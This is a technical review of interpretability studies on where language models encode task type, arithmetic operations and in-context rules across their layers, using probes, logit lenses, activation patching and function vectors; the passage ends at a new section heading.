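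Kim concludes that late MLPs, at about 75 to 95% of the depth, encode the type of task. This seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues' finding that models settle the kind of answer in the first half of their layers. But a late MLP could raise the probability of food words because earlier layers had already settled that the answer is a food. Kim's probe supports this, since it identified the task perfectly from layer 12 of the 24-layer OPT-1.3B. The late MLPs may turn that information into higher probabilities for particular words.

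### Choosing an option and finding its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find both the right option and the letter that stands for it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separates these steps with very easy questions. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is and lists four colours, so the model only has to produce the right letter.

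They copied the last token's vector from one version of a question into another, in which the right colour stood next to a different letter. In the 32-layer Olmo 7B Instruct, from layer 24 on, the copied vector switched the answer. When they instead kept the right colour in its place and changed the labels from letters to the digits 1 to 4, the switch happened from layer 29 on. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

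*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) finds that models commit to an option even earlier, before the prompt asks for a response, and link it to its symbol closer to the point of answering. If that is right, the decision may already be present at the options' tokens. The second half of the network, where A, B, C and D compete, may then only be bringing the chosen option's letter to the last token rather than working out which option is correct. Gupta and colleagues call this second phase "option-reasoning", but the ranks they measured would look the same in either case. Models that answer with a month likewise compute a number before they choose the month.

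So "options first, choice second" describes the predictions at the last token. The model may have chosen the content of its answer before the letters A to D became its top four predictions.

### Recognition and learning in in-context learning

In research on in-context learning, "task recognition" is a technical term. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, split it into task recognition, which uses the inputs and labels in the examples but not which label goes with which input, and task learning, which picks up the mapping from the pairs. If a model only recognises the task, its prediction for a new input x is the same whether or not it knows the pairing:

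p(y given x and the pairs) = p(y given x, the inputs and the labels)

They compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. The first had correct labels. The second had labels drawn at random from the valid ones, so the model could rely only on recognizing the task. The third had no instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as numbers, so the model had to learn the mapping. With random labels, performance hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. With arbitrary symbols, performance rose with both, and at 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well as with correct labels. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition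 was associated with worse in-context learning.

Recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense includes more than the set of labels. A model that could only narrow the answer to "positive" or "negative" would score at chance. Given eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) beat chance by about 10 points, so it must have used associations between texts and labels that it had already learned. The equivalent in arithmetic would be a model that is given "3 + 4 = 12" and "5 + 2 = 9" and still answers 7 to "6 + 1 =", because it has identified the task as addition and not just as producing a number.

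*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) defines recognition more narrowly, as identifying the set of labels, and learning as finding the right one. The paper looks for both abilities in attention heads, the units that make up an attention step. Each head computes its own attention weights and adds its own output to the residual stream. Llama3-8B has 1,024 heads.

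They gave every head two scores. Let a be the head's output at the last token, w(y) the row of the unembedding matrix for label y, y* the correct label, and P the projection onto the space that the labels' rows span. Then:

recognition score = ‖P a‖

learning score = average over wrong labels y of a · (w(y*) − w(y)), divided by ‖P a‖

With two labels, "positive" and "negative", the space is a plane. The recognition score is the size of the part of the head's output that lies in this plane. The learning score measures how strongly that part points from the wrong label towards the right one. Because the recognition score measures only size, a head that pushed both labels down would score as high as one that pushed both up, so the scores need a causal test.

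Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of heads of each kind, about 30 heads in Llama3-8B, and measured accuracy and the share of answers that were valid labels on seven datasets, with eight examples per prompt. Removing the recognition heads cut the share of valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy collapsed too, since an answer that isn't a valid label can't be correct. Removing the learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model still mostly answered with a label, but more often the wrong one.

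The effects also changed as expected when the researchers altered the examples. Scrambling the characters of the example texts left no mapping to learn, and removing the learning heads then hardly mattered, while removing the recognition heads was as damaging as before. When they replaced the labels with digits, the original recognition heads mattered little, but the learning heads still mattered. When they swapped "positive" and "negative" in the examples, removing the learning heads made the model more accurate, presumably because those heads had been picking up the false mapping.

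A final test added the heads' outputs to prompts without examples, a technique related to function vectors. The recognition heads' output was enough to raise accuracy to about the level reached with examples. So for the most part, the models could already judge the texts and lacked only the set of labels to answer with.

The share of valid labels corresponds to number-token mass, and either can rise without the model knowing which operation to apply. The rise in number-token mass at layer 9 of GPT-NeoX-20B would therefore count, at most, as recognition in Yang and colleagues' sense. Recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense would also require the model to identify the operation.

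### Which comes first

Yang and colleagues found an order that seems to be the opposite of Gupta and colleagues'. Their recognition heads lie deeper in the network than their learning heads. When they compared the residual stream with the labels' unembedding vectors, it matched the correct label more closely than the wrong ones after only a few layers, but it didn't match the labels more closely than all unrelated tokens until much later. Both groups tested Llama3-8B, and both used film reviews.

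Part of the conflict comes from the number of competitors in each comparison. The correct label has to outscore only one to five wrong labels to lead them, but a label has to outscore everything else in the vocabulary to overtake the unrelated tokens. The correct label can therefore lead the other labels while all the labels together still have almost no probability.

The correct label can also lead on average when the same label ranks first for every review. Suppose that at some layer the score of "positive" exceeds that of "negative" by 3 on positive reviews and by 1 on negative ones. The correct label's lead is then +3 and −1, or +1 on average. The review already affects the scores, but not enough to change the top label. A layer like this would fit both Yang and colleagues' early lead for the correct label and the default to "positive" that Gupta and colleagues saw in Pythia-6.9B.

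The lenses also differ. Yang and colleagues used the unembedding vectors directly, without the tuned lens's trained correction, which could make the labels appear later. Running the tuned lens on their prompts would show how much of the disagreement this explains. Until then, the safer claim is that the valid options often become the top predictions before the right one reliably leads them, though information about the right answer may be present earlier.

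### Frequency and copying

A sceptic could say that none of this requires the model to settle on a kind of answer. Some tokens may rise because they are common, and others because they are in the prompt, where the labels appear several times across four worked examples.

Models do fall back on token frequency when the context is uninformative. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction in the unembedding matrix that encodes how often each token occurs in training text. The final vector points further in that direction when the context gives less information, as in "In this world, we can find the" compared with "In the Louvre, we can find the". They measured only the final vector, so their result doesn't directly explain the early layers. But frequency alone can't explain why letters rise for MMLU and sentiment words for reviews, because a token's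 training frequency is the same for both prompts.

Liu and colleagues speculate that models may have similar defaults for whole categories, such as numerals, which they use when they can predict the type of the next token but not the token itself. The probability NeoX gives to number tokens might reflect such a default. If so, the probability of each number token should follow its frequency in the training data, with common numbers such as 10 and 100 ahead of 442. This would be easy to check because NeoX's training data is public.

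Copying is harder to rule out. Yang and colleagues found that their recognition heads overlap strongly with induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed. The recognition heads also attend more to the example labels than other heads do. Identifying the set of labels during in-context learning may largely consist of copying them.

But some early candidates have no source in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues relabelled the options Q, Z, R and X in the question and the worked examples. Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct still gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D in earlier layers, then switched abruptly to the right symbols at layer 29 of 32 and layer 23 of 28, respectively. The models must have learned in training that such questions usually take these letters. When the labels were 1 to 4, which are also common in multiple-choice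 questions, the probability of A to D stayed negligible. The "neutral" in Llama3-8B's middle layers is probably another expected answer that the prompt didn't offer.

For sums, the equivalent control would be a prompt whose answer is a different kind of token from its operands, such as "Three hundred and six plus one hundred and thirty-six, written in digits, is". If numeral tokens still rose early, the model could not have copied them from the operands.

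## Inferring the operation from a word problem

In the prompt "306 + 136 =", the plus sign gives the operation, so any information about the operation at the last token may be little more than a copy of that sign. A word problem has no such sign. If Emma has 5 apples, the model has to infer addition from "buys" when she buys 3 more, and subtraction from "eats" when she eats 3.

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (EMNLP 2025), Cheng, Cao and colleagues used word problems to test whether a model identifies the operation before it computes the result. (CoT, or chain of thought, is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.) They conclude that it does, and call the process "abstract-then-compute". Their study is probably the most direct test of the question, because they made a model apply the operation from one problem to the numbers from another.

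### The problems and the patching score

The researchers had a language model write 1,200 templates, 150 for each of eight expressions. Four of the expressions have one operation (x + y, x − y, x × y and x ÷ y) and four have two, such as x + y − z. The templates come in pairs that are as similar as possible except for the operation. In one pair, someone finds x seashells at the beach, and then either finds y more the next day or loses y to the tide. The researchers filled in first names and whole numbers up to 50 to make 3,600 problems.

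At least one pair seems to have its labels swapped. In that pair, a problem that asks how much disk space remains after saving photos is labeled as addition. Any such errors in the data would probably weaken the measured effects, because the researchers would have been looking for the wrong answer.

Cheng and colleagues examined the layers of three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3 8B (32 layers), Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which meant solving the whole problem in the forward pass that produces the answer.

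Their main measure is a patching effect, which compares two answers. Let D be the logit of the source problem's answer minus the logit of the destination problem's answer. Then:

patching effect = (D after patching − D in the destination run) / (D in the source run − D in the destination run)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that the destination run now favors the source's answer as strongly as the source run did. In a hypothetical example, suppose the source is 5 + 3, the destination is 5 − 3, and D is 6 in the source run and −6 in the destination run. A patch that brings D to 0 scores 0.5 and leaves 8 and 2 tied. The score is the same whether the patch raises the logit of 8 by 6 or lowers the logit of 2 by 6, so a patch can get an intermediate score by making the original answer less likely without raising the logit of the source's answer.

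### Operation, operands, result

In Llama-3 8B, information about the operation reaches the last token first. In addition problems, the logit lens shows attention at layers 13 and 14 adding information that decodes as "+", "plus" or "add". Earlier layers seem to contain some information about operators in general, but addition and subtraction problems only begin to differ at layers 13 and 14. Copying the last token's vector between two problems with the same numbers but different operations also starts to affect the answer at about layer 13.

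The operands follow at layers 15 and 16, again through attention. The calculation seems to begin at layer 18, where patching an MLP's output has its largest effect.

A separate experiment supports the last of these layers. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) trained separate linear probes for symbolic arithmetic, Python code and word problems to read the answer from the last token in the base version of the same model. In all three formats, the probe's accuracy first passed 50% at layer 19. Each probe covered all four operations. A linear probe can't add two stored operands in one problem and subtract them in the next, so the success of these probes is better evidence that the model had computed the answer than the success of a probe trained only on sums.

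The answer appears at the same layer in word problems as in symbolic ones, which suggests that working out the operation from the words takes no extra layers at the last token, although the measure can't detect a delay of less than a layer. Perhaps the model infers the operation at earlier tokens, such as the verb, and attention then moves it to the last token in time for the same late layers to use. Naganna and colleagues also found that many of the same late MLP neurons contribute to the answer in all three formats.

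In Llama-3 8B, the lens shows the operator before the operands, and patching changes the answer from the same layers on, so both methods give the same timing for the operation. In GPT-NeoX-20B, by contrast, the answer to small additions had usually reached the top of the lens's ranking before "+" appeared.

### Patching 5 + 3 into 11 − 7

To tell a copied operation from a copied answer, Cheng and colleagues ran a second set of tests in which both the operation and the numbers differ. In their example, the source problem is 5 + 3 and the destination is 11 − 7. They copied the last token's vector after one layer, let the remaining layers run, and tracked three possible answers:

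- 4, the destination's own answer
- 8, the source's answer
- 18, which is 11 + 7, the source's operation applied to the destination's operands.

The probability of 18 starts to rise with vectors from layer 13, peaks at layer 14, and drops at layer 15, when the copied vector starts to contain the source's operands as well. The probability of 4 falls after layer 13. The probability of 8 keeps rising and is close to 1 by layer 18. The same pattern appeared with other combinations of operations.

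The brief rise of 18 shows that, at layer 14, the last token holds the operation in a form that later layers can apply to operands from a different prompt. The source run never contained 11 or 7, so the copied vector can't have contained 18 or a partly computed version of it. Without the patch, the destination run was moving toward 4. To compute 18, the later layers had to take addition from the copied vector and apply it to 11 and 7 from the rest of the destination prompt.

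The test also implies that both operands, 11 and 7, were still available separately at layer 14. If the model had already reduced them to 4 somewhere else in the prompt and passed on only the result, supplying addition at that layer could not have produced 18.

The swap at NeoX's layer 14 lacked this control. Damage is also a much less plausible explanation for a rise in the probability of 18 than for the fall in probability measured there.

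### Problems with letters instead of numbers

Even so, the source problem in that example has its own answer, and its operands arrive only a layer or two after the operation. Cheng and colleagues removed both complications by using a source problem with letters, such as one about someone who has x apples and gives away y. The correct answer is "x − y", so the model's first output token should be "x". They copied the last token's vector from this problem into 5 + 3.

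The probability of 2, which is 5 − 3, rises from layer 13 and peaks at layer 15, where it overtakes that of 8. It then declines, presumably because the later vectors increasingly encode the output "x". Since the source contained no numbers, it can only have supplied the operation, and the later layers took 5 and 3 from the destination problem.

The results were almost the same whether the two problems were near copies of each other or came from random templates, so the copied information is not specific to apples or to the phrase "gives away". Multiplication and division transferred too. When the researchers copied either into an addition problem, the copied operation's answer overtook the sum.

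The answer to the source problem would begin with "x" whether the problem called for addition or subtraction, so the model doesn't need to know the operation to write the next token. Its middle layers already encode the operation anyway. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model prepares for tokens beyond the next one.

An activation that makes a model perform a task in another prompt is called a task vector or function vector. Researchers usually extract these vectors from worked examples rather than from written descriptions of the task.

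### How complete the transfer is

Cheng and colleagues measured log-probabilities in these tests and did not report how often the patched model would have answered 18. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is large on a logarithmic scale, but the model would still almost never give that answer. Their claim that the answer flips is clearer evidence, but in the tests with letters they compared only the two numbers and left out "x". The answer 2 became more likely than 8, but it may not have become more likely than "x". This omission matters because the copied vector may have carried an instruction to answer with a letter as well as an instruction to subtract.

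They also tracked too few numbers to rule out a simpler explanation. A vector that encoded only that the answer is larger than the first operand would make 17, 18 and 19 all more likely than 4. The multiplication result makes this explanation less likely, because 5 + 3 and 5 × 3 are both larger than 5 and the patch still favoured the product. Comparing 18 with 17 and 19 would show whether the vector carries more specific information.

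The operation and operands may not be completely separate at layers 13 and 14 either. The probability of 8 starts to rise at layer 13, two layers before the source's operands are supposed to arrive. Some information about 5 and 3 may have arrived early, or 8 may have gained a little because 4 was losing probability.

Patching a single layer at a single position can also miss part of an effect because, as in NeoX, later attention steps can bring the original operation in again. This could explain an incomplete transfer. It also means that a weak effect at layer 12 would not show that the model had yet to infer the operation. The model may have inferred it well before layer 13, at the verb or in the final question. At layers 13 and 14, the operation reaches the last token in a form strong enough to change the answer.

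From layer 15 on, the patch copies the source's operands as well as its operation, so there is no reason to expect the model to use 11 and 7. The decline of the answer 18 after layer 14 therefore also does not mean that the operation has merged with the operands by then. To find out how long the operation stays separate, researchers would have to replace only the part of the vector that encodes it and leave the destination's operands in place.

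### The order in other models and longer problems

The order was the same in both Qwen models, although each step came later. Their results are harder to interpret in one way, because Qwen 2.5 writes numbers one digit at a time. The prediction at the last token therefore covers only the first digit, which is the same for 18 and 14.

Llama-3 8B solved just 16.5% of the two-step problems, so Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis only in the Qwen models. Unlike one-step problems, two-step problems can show whether the model holds the operations separately. If the source is x − y − z and the destination is a + b + c, an answer of a − b + c would mean that only the first operation had transferred.

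Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for a similar order in realistic multi-step problems. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so her income is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2. By layer 22, a probe at the last token could detect which operators the solution needs, but could no longer detect the names and objects in the story. The numbers became detectable at layer 40, and the answer gradually became detectable after that.

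Between these layers, at layer 36, they place the complete plan of which operations to carry out. A probe can't easily test for a plan because many different formulas are equivalent, so they used patching:

1. Take a problem and a longer version of it that requires one extra operation.
2. Give the model a written solution to the shorter problem. For the longer one, this solution lacks a step.
3. Run both, and copy the vector at the end of the written solution from the shorter problem's run into the longer one's.
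4. Measure whether the model now announces its final answer or goes on calculating.

The patching effect on the marker that announces the answer rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36. By then, the model treated the incomplete solution as complete. But a vector that encoded only "finished" would have the same effect, so this test is weaker evidence of a usable operation than the 18 in the one-step problems, where the later layers had to carry out the operation.

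The researchers also disabled 297 attention heads in layers 23 to 36. Accuracy on problems the model normally solves fell to 2%, while disabling the same number of random heads in other layers left it at 98%. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were off, judged a sample of the wrong solutions. With the 297 heads disabled, 91% of the failures came from wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% for the random heads. In one problem, a fog bank took 398 minutes to cover 3 miles, and the model had to find how long it would take to cover a 42-mile city. It calculated the time per mile correctly but then answered 398. The results suggest that the model uses layers 23 to 36 to work out the operations. They don't show that these particular heads matter more than others in those layers, because the random heads all came from other layers.

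The table shows where the two studies place each stage, with relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Study | Operation | Operands | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Cheng and colleagues | 13–14 (0.41–0.44) | 15–16 (0.47–0.50) | from 18 (0.56) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Cheng and colleagues | 18–20 (0.64–0.71) | not stated | from 22–23 (0.79–0.82) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Cheng and colleagues | 29–32 (0.60–0.67) | not stated | from 36 (0.75) |
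| Qwen 2.5 14B | Qu and Gomes | by 31 (0.65) | 37 (0.77) | after 37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qu and Gomes | by 36 (0.45) | 40 (0.50) | after 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qu and Gomes | by 27 (0.64) | 32 (0.76) | after 32 |

Both studies tested Qwen 2.5 14B, with different problems and largely different methods, and they agree to within about a layer on where the model infers the operation. They agree less well on the later steps. One has the calculation starting at layer 36, while the other has the operands arriving at layer 37. The difference may come from the problems or from how each study counts layers. But the start of calculation isn't fixed even within this model, since Li and colleagues found intermediate results in it as early as layer 31.

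The relative depths are similar in the two Llama models, despite their difference in size, but Qwen and Gemma identify the operation much later. Qwen 2.5 7B does so at a greater relative depth than Llama-3 8B starts to calculate. All of these models identify the operation before they calculate, but how early they identify it varies, and the gap between the two steps is short, at four or five layers out of 32 in Llama-3 8B.

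### Setting up a problem and calculating the answer

Cheng and colleagues also asked which of the two steps models are worse at. They used GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that take two to eight steps. In one, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The researchers tested the steps separately:

- For setting up, the model reads the problem and writes an expression, 12 × (50/60), without working it out. In another version, the problem has letters instead of numbers and the answer is x × (y/60).
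- For calculating, the model receives 12 × (50/60) and has to give the result, 10.

Without written reasoning, models were better at setting up problems than at calculating the answers. Llama-3 8B gave a correct symbolic expression for 45.7% of the problems. Written reasoning raised its calculation accuracy by 64.8 percentage points, so its calculation accuracy without written reasoning was at most 35.2%. Qwen 2.5 32B, also without written reasoning, set up 76.8% of the problems correctly and calculated at most 41.8% correctly.

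Written reasoning helped mostly with calculation, adding an average of 58.7 points across four models, compared with 17.6 for setting up the problem with numbers and 6.7 for setting it up with letters. Cheng and colleagues conclude that when models can't write out their reasoning, their final answers are limited overwhelmingly by calculation.

However, the comparison favours setting up the expression over calculating its result. An expression such as 12 × (50/60) takes several tokens, so the network runs several times to write it. The model can determine "12" in one run and the division in a later one, using everything it has written so far. When calculating, it has to produce the result immediately, often in a single run. Part of the gap may reflect how many runs each task allows rather than how hard each step is. In that case, the results don't show that a model could work out a whole multi-step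 expression in one run.

The gap also depends on the number of steps. On SVAMP, a benchmark of one-step word problems, even Llama-3 1B and 3B calculated well, often better than they set up the problems. The behavioural result therefore gives only limited support to the findings about layers, nearly all of which come from one-step problems.

Calais, Franco and colleagues (2025) found the opposite weakness. In *Disentangling Text and Math in Word Problems*, they converted questions from GSM8K and Brazil's national college entrance exam into pure mathematics, and they report that small models have more trouble interpreting the text than solving the equations.

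The problems in the layer experiments are also short, in English, and contain no irrelevant information. Adding irrelevant information can affect the step that those experiments isolate. When Qu and Gomes inserted a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy with written reasoning fell from 95% to 78%. In problems the model got wrong, they then replaced the vectors of the question's tokens with those from a version with a harmless clause. This restored the correct answer almost completely up to layer 22 and hardly at all by layer 36. The model works out its operations between those layers.

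Cheng and colleagues suggested that models may do worse on altered problems mainly because of arithmetic errors. For problems with irrelevant clauses, the evidence from Qu and Gomes suggests that models choose the wrong operations instead. Both findings can hold if written reasoning removes most arithmetic errors but not the errors in setting up the problem.

Setting up the problem also becomes the main difficulty when the mathematics gets harder. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) rewrote competition problems as realistic scenarios and tested 61 models on them. Embedding a problem in a story, without making the reasoning more complex, lowered accuracy by 13 points on average for both open and proprietary models. Most errors came from formulating the problem incorrectly, which happened more often when the original problem was harder.

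## How an operation shown by examples is represented

Some prompts show an operation only through examples. In "3 → 8, 10 → 15, 21 →", the rule is to add 5, and a model that continues with 26 must have inferred it from the examples. In 2023, two groups of researchers found that a single vector can encode such a rule. When they inserted the vector into a prompt without examples, the model followed the rule. Most of their tasks involved words, such as giving a country's capital or a word's opposite. Later studies of arithmetic tasks allow a closer look at whether the model has the whole rule before it starts to calculate.

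### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model's earlier layers compress the examples into a rule at the last token, and that its later layers apply the rule to the query. They separated the two stages as follows:

1. Give the model some examples and a dummy query, such as "apple → red, lime → green, plum →".
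2. Save the vector at the last arrow after a chosen middle layer. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on the real query alone, "corn →", and overwrite the arrow's vector after the same layer with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and check whether the model answers "yellow".

The model produced the task vector without "corn" in its input, so the vector can't contain the answer. If the model then outputs "yellow", the vector must have carried some information about the rule.

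Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a task vector, accuracy was 10–20%. The vector also had a strong effect when it conflicted with the prompt. In one test, the examples changed present-tense verbs to the past tense, but the inserted vector came from a task that required the "-ing" form, and the model gave the "-ing" form in 95% of cases.

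Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vector from the outputs of individual attention heads:

1. For one task, collect prompts with ten examples that the model completes correctly. Average each head's output at the last token over these prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples so that they no longer show the rule.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises, and repeat this for every head and many prompts and tasks.
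4. Select the heads with the largest average effects and add up their average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add the function vector to the last token's residual stream in a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network.

In symbols, for a head with average output ā on the task:

effect of the head = p(correct, with the head's output set to ā) − p(correct, without the change)

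function vector = sum of ā over the selected heads

A task vector is therefore the last token's entire residual stream state at one layer, including traces of the dummy query, and it replaces the existing state when inserted. A function vector contains only the average contributions of the selected heads and is added to the existing state.

Todd and colleagues selected 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 50 of the 2,816 in GPT-NeoX-20B. On six tasks, they tested the function vectors on queries that the models could answer when given ten examples. Without examples, GPT-NeoX-20B answered 6.7% of these queries correctly, and the function vector raised this to 57.1%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

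In GPT-NeoX-20B, the vector was added at layer 15 of 44, almost the same depth at which swapping information about the plus or minus sign affected the model's answers to sums. None of the six tasks is arithmetic, but the result suggests that the last two-thirds of this model can carry out a rule supplied from elsewhere.

On some of these tasks, a vector could work by carrying only the kind of answer, not the operation. If it merely made capital cities more likely, "France →" might well produce "Paris", because the query supplies the rest. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often favour words from the right set, but that this information alone was not enough to reconstruct a working vector. The vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers. A vector that only raised the scores of certain words should still work there, so later layers seem to have to process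 it further.

### How the examples combine

Neither 2023 paper explained how a model builds the vector from its examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found good evidence for a similar idea about function vectors. For each example, they let the last token attend only to that example and the query, then extracted a vector. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 in Gemma-2 2B. Inserting the sum into prompts without examples also recovered most of the full vector's effect.

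The weights depend on how informative the examples are. An example such as "2 → 4" fits both "add 2" and "double", while "3 → 5" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues studied other tasks, using prompts that mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples, and found that the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This preference was stronger when the examples could exchange information through attention, so the model does more than average the examples independently.

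Two further studies question whether each task has a single vector. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, argued that summing a few selected heads with equal weight discards smaller contributions. They trained a weight for every head and built a separate vector for each layer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from prompts in different formats and found them nearly orthogonal, pointing in almost unrelated directions.

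That can be true even though Todd and colleagues found that a vector from one prompt template often works in others, because a model can respond to a vector that it would not have formed itself in that format. When an inserted vector works, it shows that later layers can use it, but not that the same vector is present whenever the model does the task.

### Where in the prompt the rule becomes usable

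*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examined at which tokens a transferable task representation forms. The prompts alternated questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:". For each of these formatting tokens, the researchers tested whether a linear probe could identify the task and whether the token's vector could transfer the task to a prompt without examples.

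In Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the probe distinguished 14 tasks almost perfectly at all the formatting tokens. It still did well on a subset of tasks with a shared vocabulary, so it wasn't only detecting which words were in the prompt. But for most tasks, only the colon just before an answer gave a vector that transferred. Vectors from the other formatting tokens restored almost none of the accuracy. This is the clearest example so far of information about an operation that a probe can read but that doesn't make later layers perform the operation.

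The division is less sharp than this, because it also matters where a vector is inserted. In their main test, Li and colleagues moved each vector to the matching token in the new prompt. When they instead took the vector from the colon after "Q" and inserted it at the colon before the answer, it partly restored the task. Some of the usable information may therefore already be present at the earlier colon, even though the model doesn't normally draw its answer from that position.

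Even at the right token, the vector may cover only part of a task. Some prompts required several outputs, each following a different rule. For example, the first output might be the opposite of the first word, while the second followed another rule. The vector at the colon supported the first output, but its effect weakened for later ones. Representations of the later steps formed at the commas between the outputs. When every output followed the same rule, one vector could sometimes support the whole answer.

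The exceptions were two counting tasks, in which the model had to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The model improved with more examples, but even with 32, the transferred vector recovered less than half of the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks may require the model to keep track of intermediate states, which one vector at one layer might not capture. This is a reason for caution about arithmetic with several steps.

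*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Replacing the activation at a single position never transferred the task at any of the 28 layers, although a probe at the examples' positions identified the task with 100% accuracy. Replacing the activations at all of the examples' outputs together, at about 30% of the depth, transferred it in up to 96% of cases. The model may recover the original task from the examples left unchanged, but this can't be the whole explanation for the single-position failures, because Hendel and colleagues' vectors worked even against conflicting examples.

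### Instructions and examples

A model could in principle form the same internal instruction from the prompt "Map a country to its capital" as from a list of countries with their capitals. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested this by extracting function vectors from written instructions. In place of shuffled examples, they used text unrelated to the task, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for a different task.

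The new vectors raised accuracy without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but they came mostly from different heads. The two types of prompt shared only 7 of their 20 most important heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. That is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, which could mean that they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well for some models, so part of the benefit came from the stronger intervention. Heads chosen for instructions were more useful for building vectors from examples than heads chosen for examples were for building vectors from instructions. Davidson and colleagues note that a common representation might still exist in a form that function vectors don't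 capture.

Instruction vectors worked better in models with further training after pre-training. In the OLMo 2 family, they improved after training on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses. Some base models could still use an instruction vector taken from their further-trained version. So the later layers of those base models could already carry out the instruction, but the models lacked a good way to form the vector from the text.

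The prompt "Please calculate 306 + 136 =" contains both an instruction and a plus sign, so an attention head identified using prompts that show the operation through examples may not be the one that introduces the addition operation here.

### Adding a hidden number

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) chose tasks in which the query gives no hint of the rule. Each prompt had five examples of the form "x → x + k", where x ranged from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30. The answer to "21 →", for instance, would be 26 if the examples added 5, but 38 if they added 17. Llama-3-8B-instruct got 87% right.

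A vector from the top 33 heads chosen by Todd and colleagues' method gave only 31% accuracy on prompts without examples. Hu and colleagues instead trained a coefficient between 0 and 1 for each of the 1,024 heads, with a penalty that pushed most coefficients to zero. This also left 33 heads, but their summed outputs reached 85% accuracy.

They then removed information about k from some of these heads by replacing each head's output for a particular k with its average over all values of k. With only three heads left unaltered, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, accuracy was still 79%. In ordinary prompts with five examples, removing k from these three heads alone cut accuracy from 87% to 43%. That is still well above the 3% or so that guessing among 30 values of k would give, so the model must have other ways of carrying information about k.

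Each head represents k in only six dimensions, which vary with k as waves of different periods. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 encode the last digit, so they have the same values for 7 and 17. Slower waves with periods 25 and 50 encode the rough size of k and differ between 7 and 17. When Hu and colleagues kept only these six dimensions in each head, accuracy barely fell, from 79% to 76%.

To find out where k comes from, they split each head's output into the contributions of individual tokens. Most of the relevant information came from the examples' answers. At the "8" in "3 → 8", for example, the heads extracted a signal for 5. This held even when the examples in one prompt disagreed about k. The model therefore appears to work out each difference, such as 8 − 3, at the example's answer and then carry it to the last token, so that it can add 5 to a new number such as 21.

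The function vectors were averages over many queries, so they could not contain the answer to a particular one, and the later layers had to combine k with the new number. Layers 13 and 15 are close to the layers where Cheng and colleagues found that the operation and operands of a word problem reach the last token in Llama-3 8B, a few layers before the model begins to calculate.

But the experiment isolates the number to add, not addition itself. Every prompt involved addition, so averaging over all values of k leaves anything that represents "add" intact. Hu and colleagues suspect that the other 30 heads mainly carry formatting information, such as that the output should be a number, but those heads might equally carry the instruction to add. Including tasks such as "multiply by k" would help distinguish these possibilities. Although k is part of the rule that the examples show, it is an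 operand in the calculation, so the three heads may only supply an operand.

### Adding one to an ordinary sum

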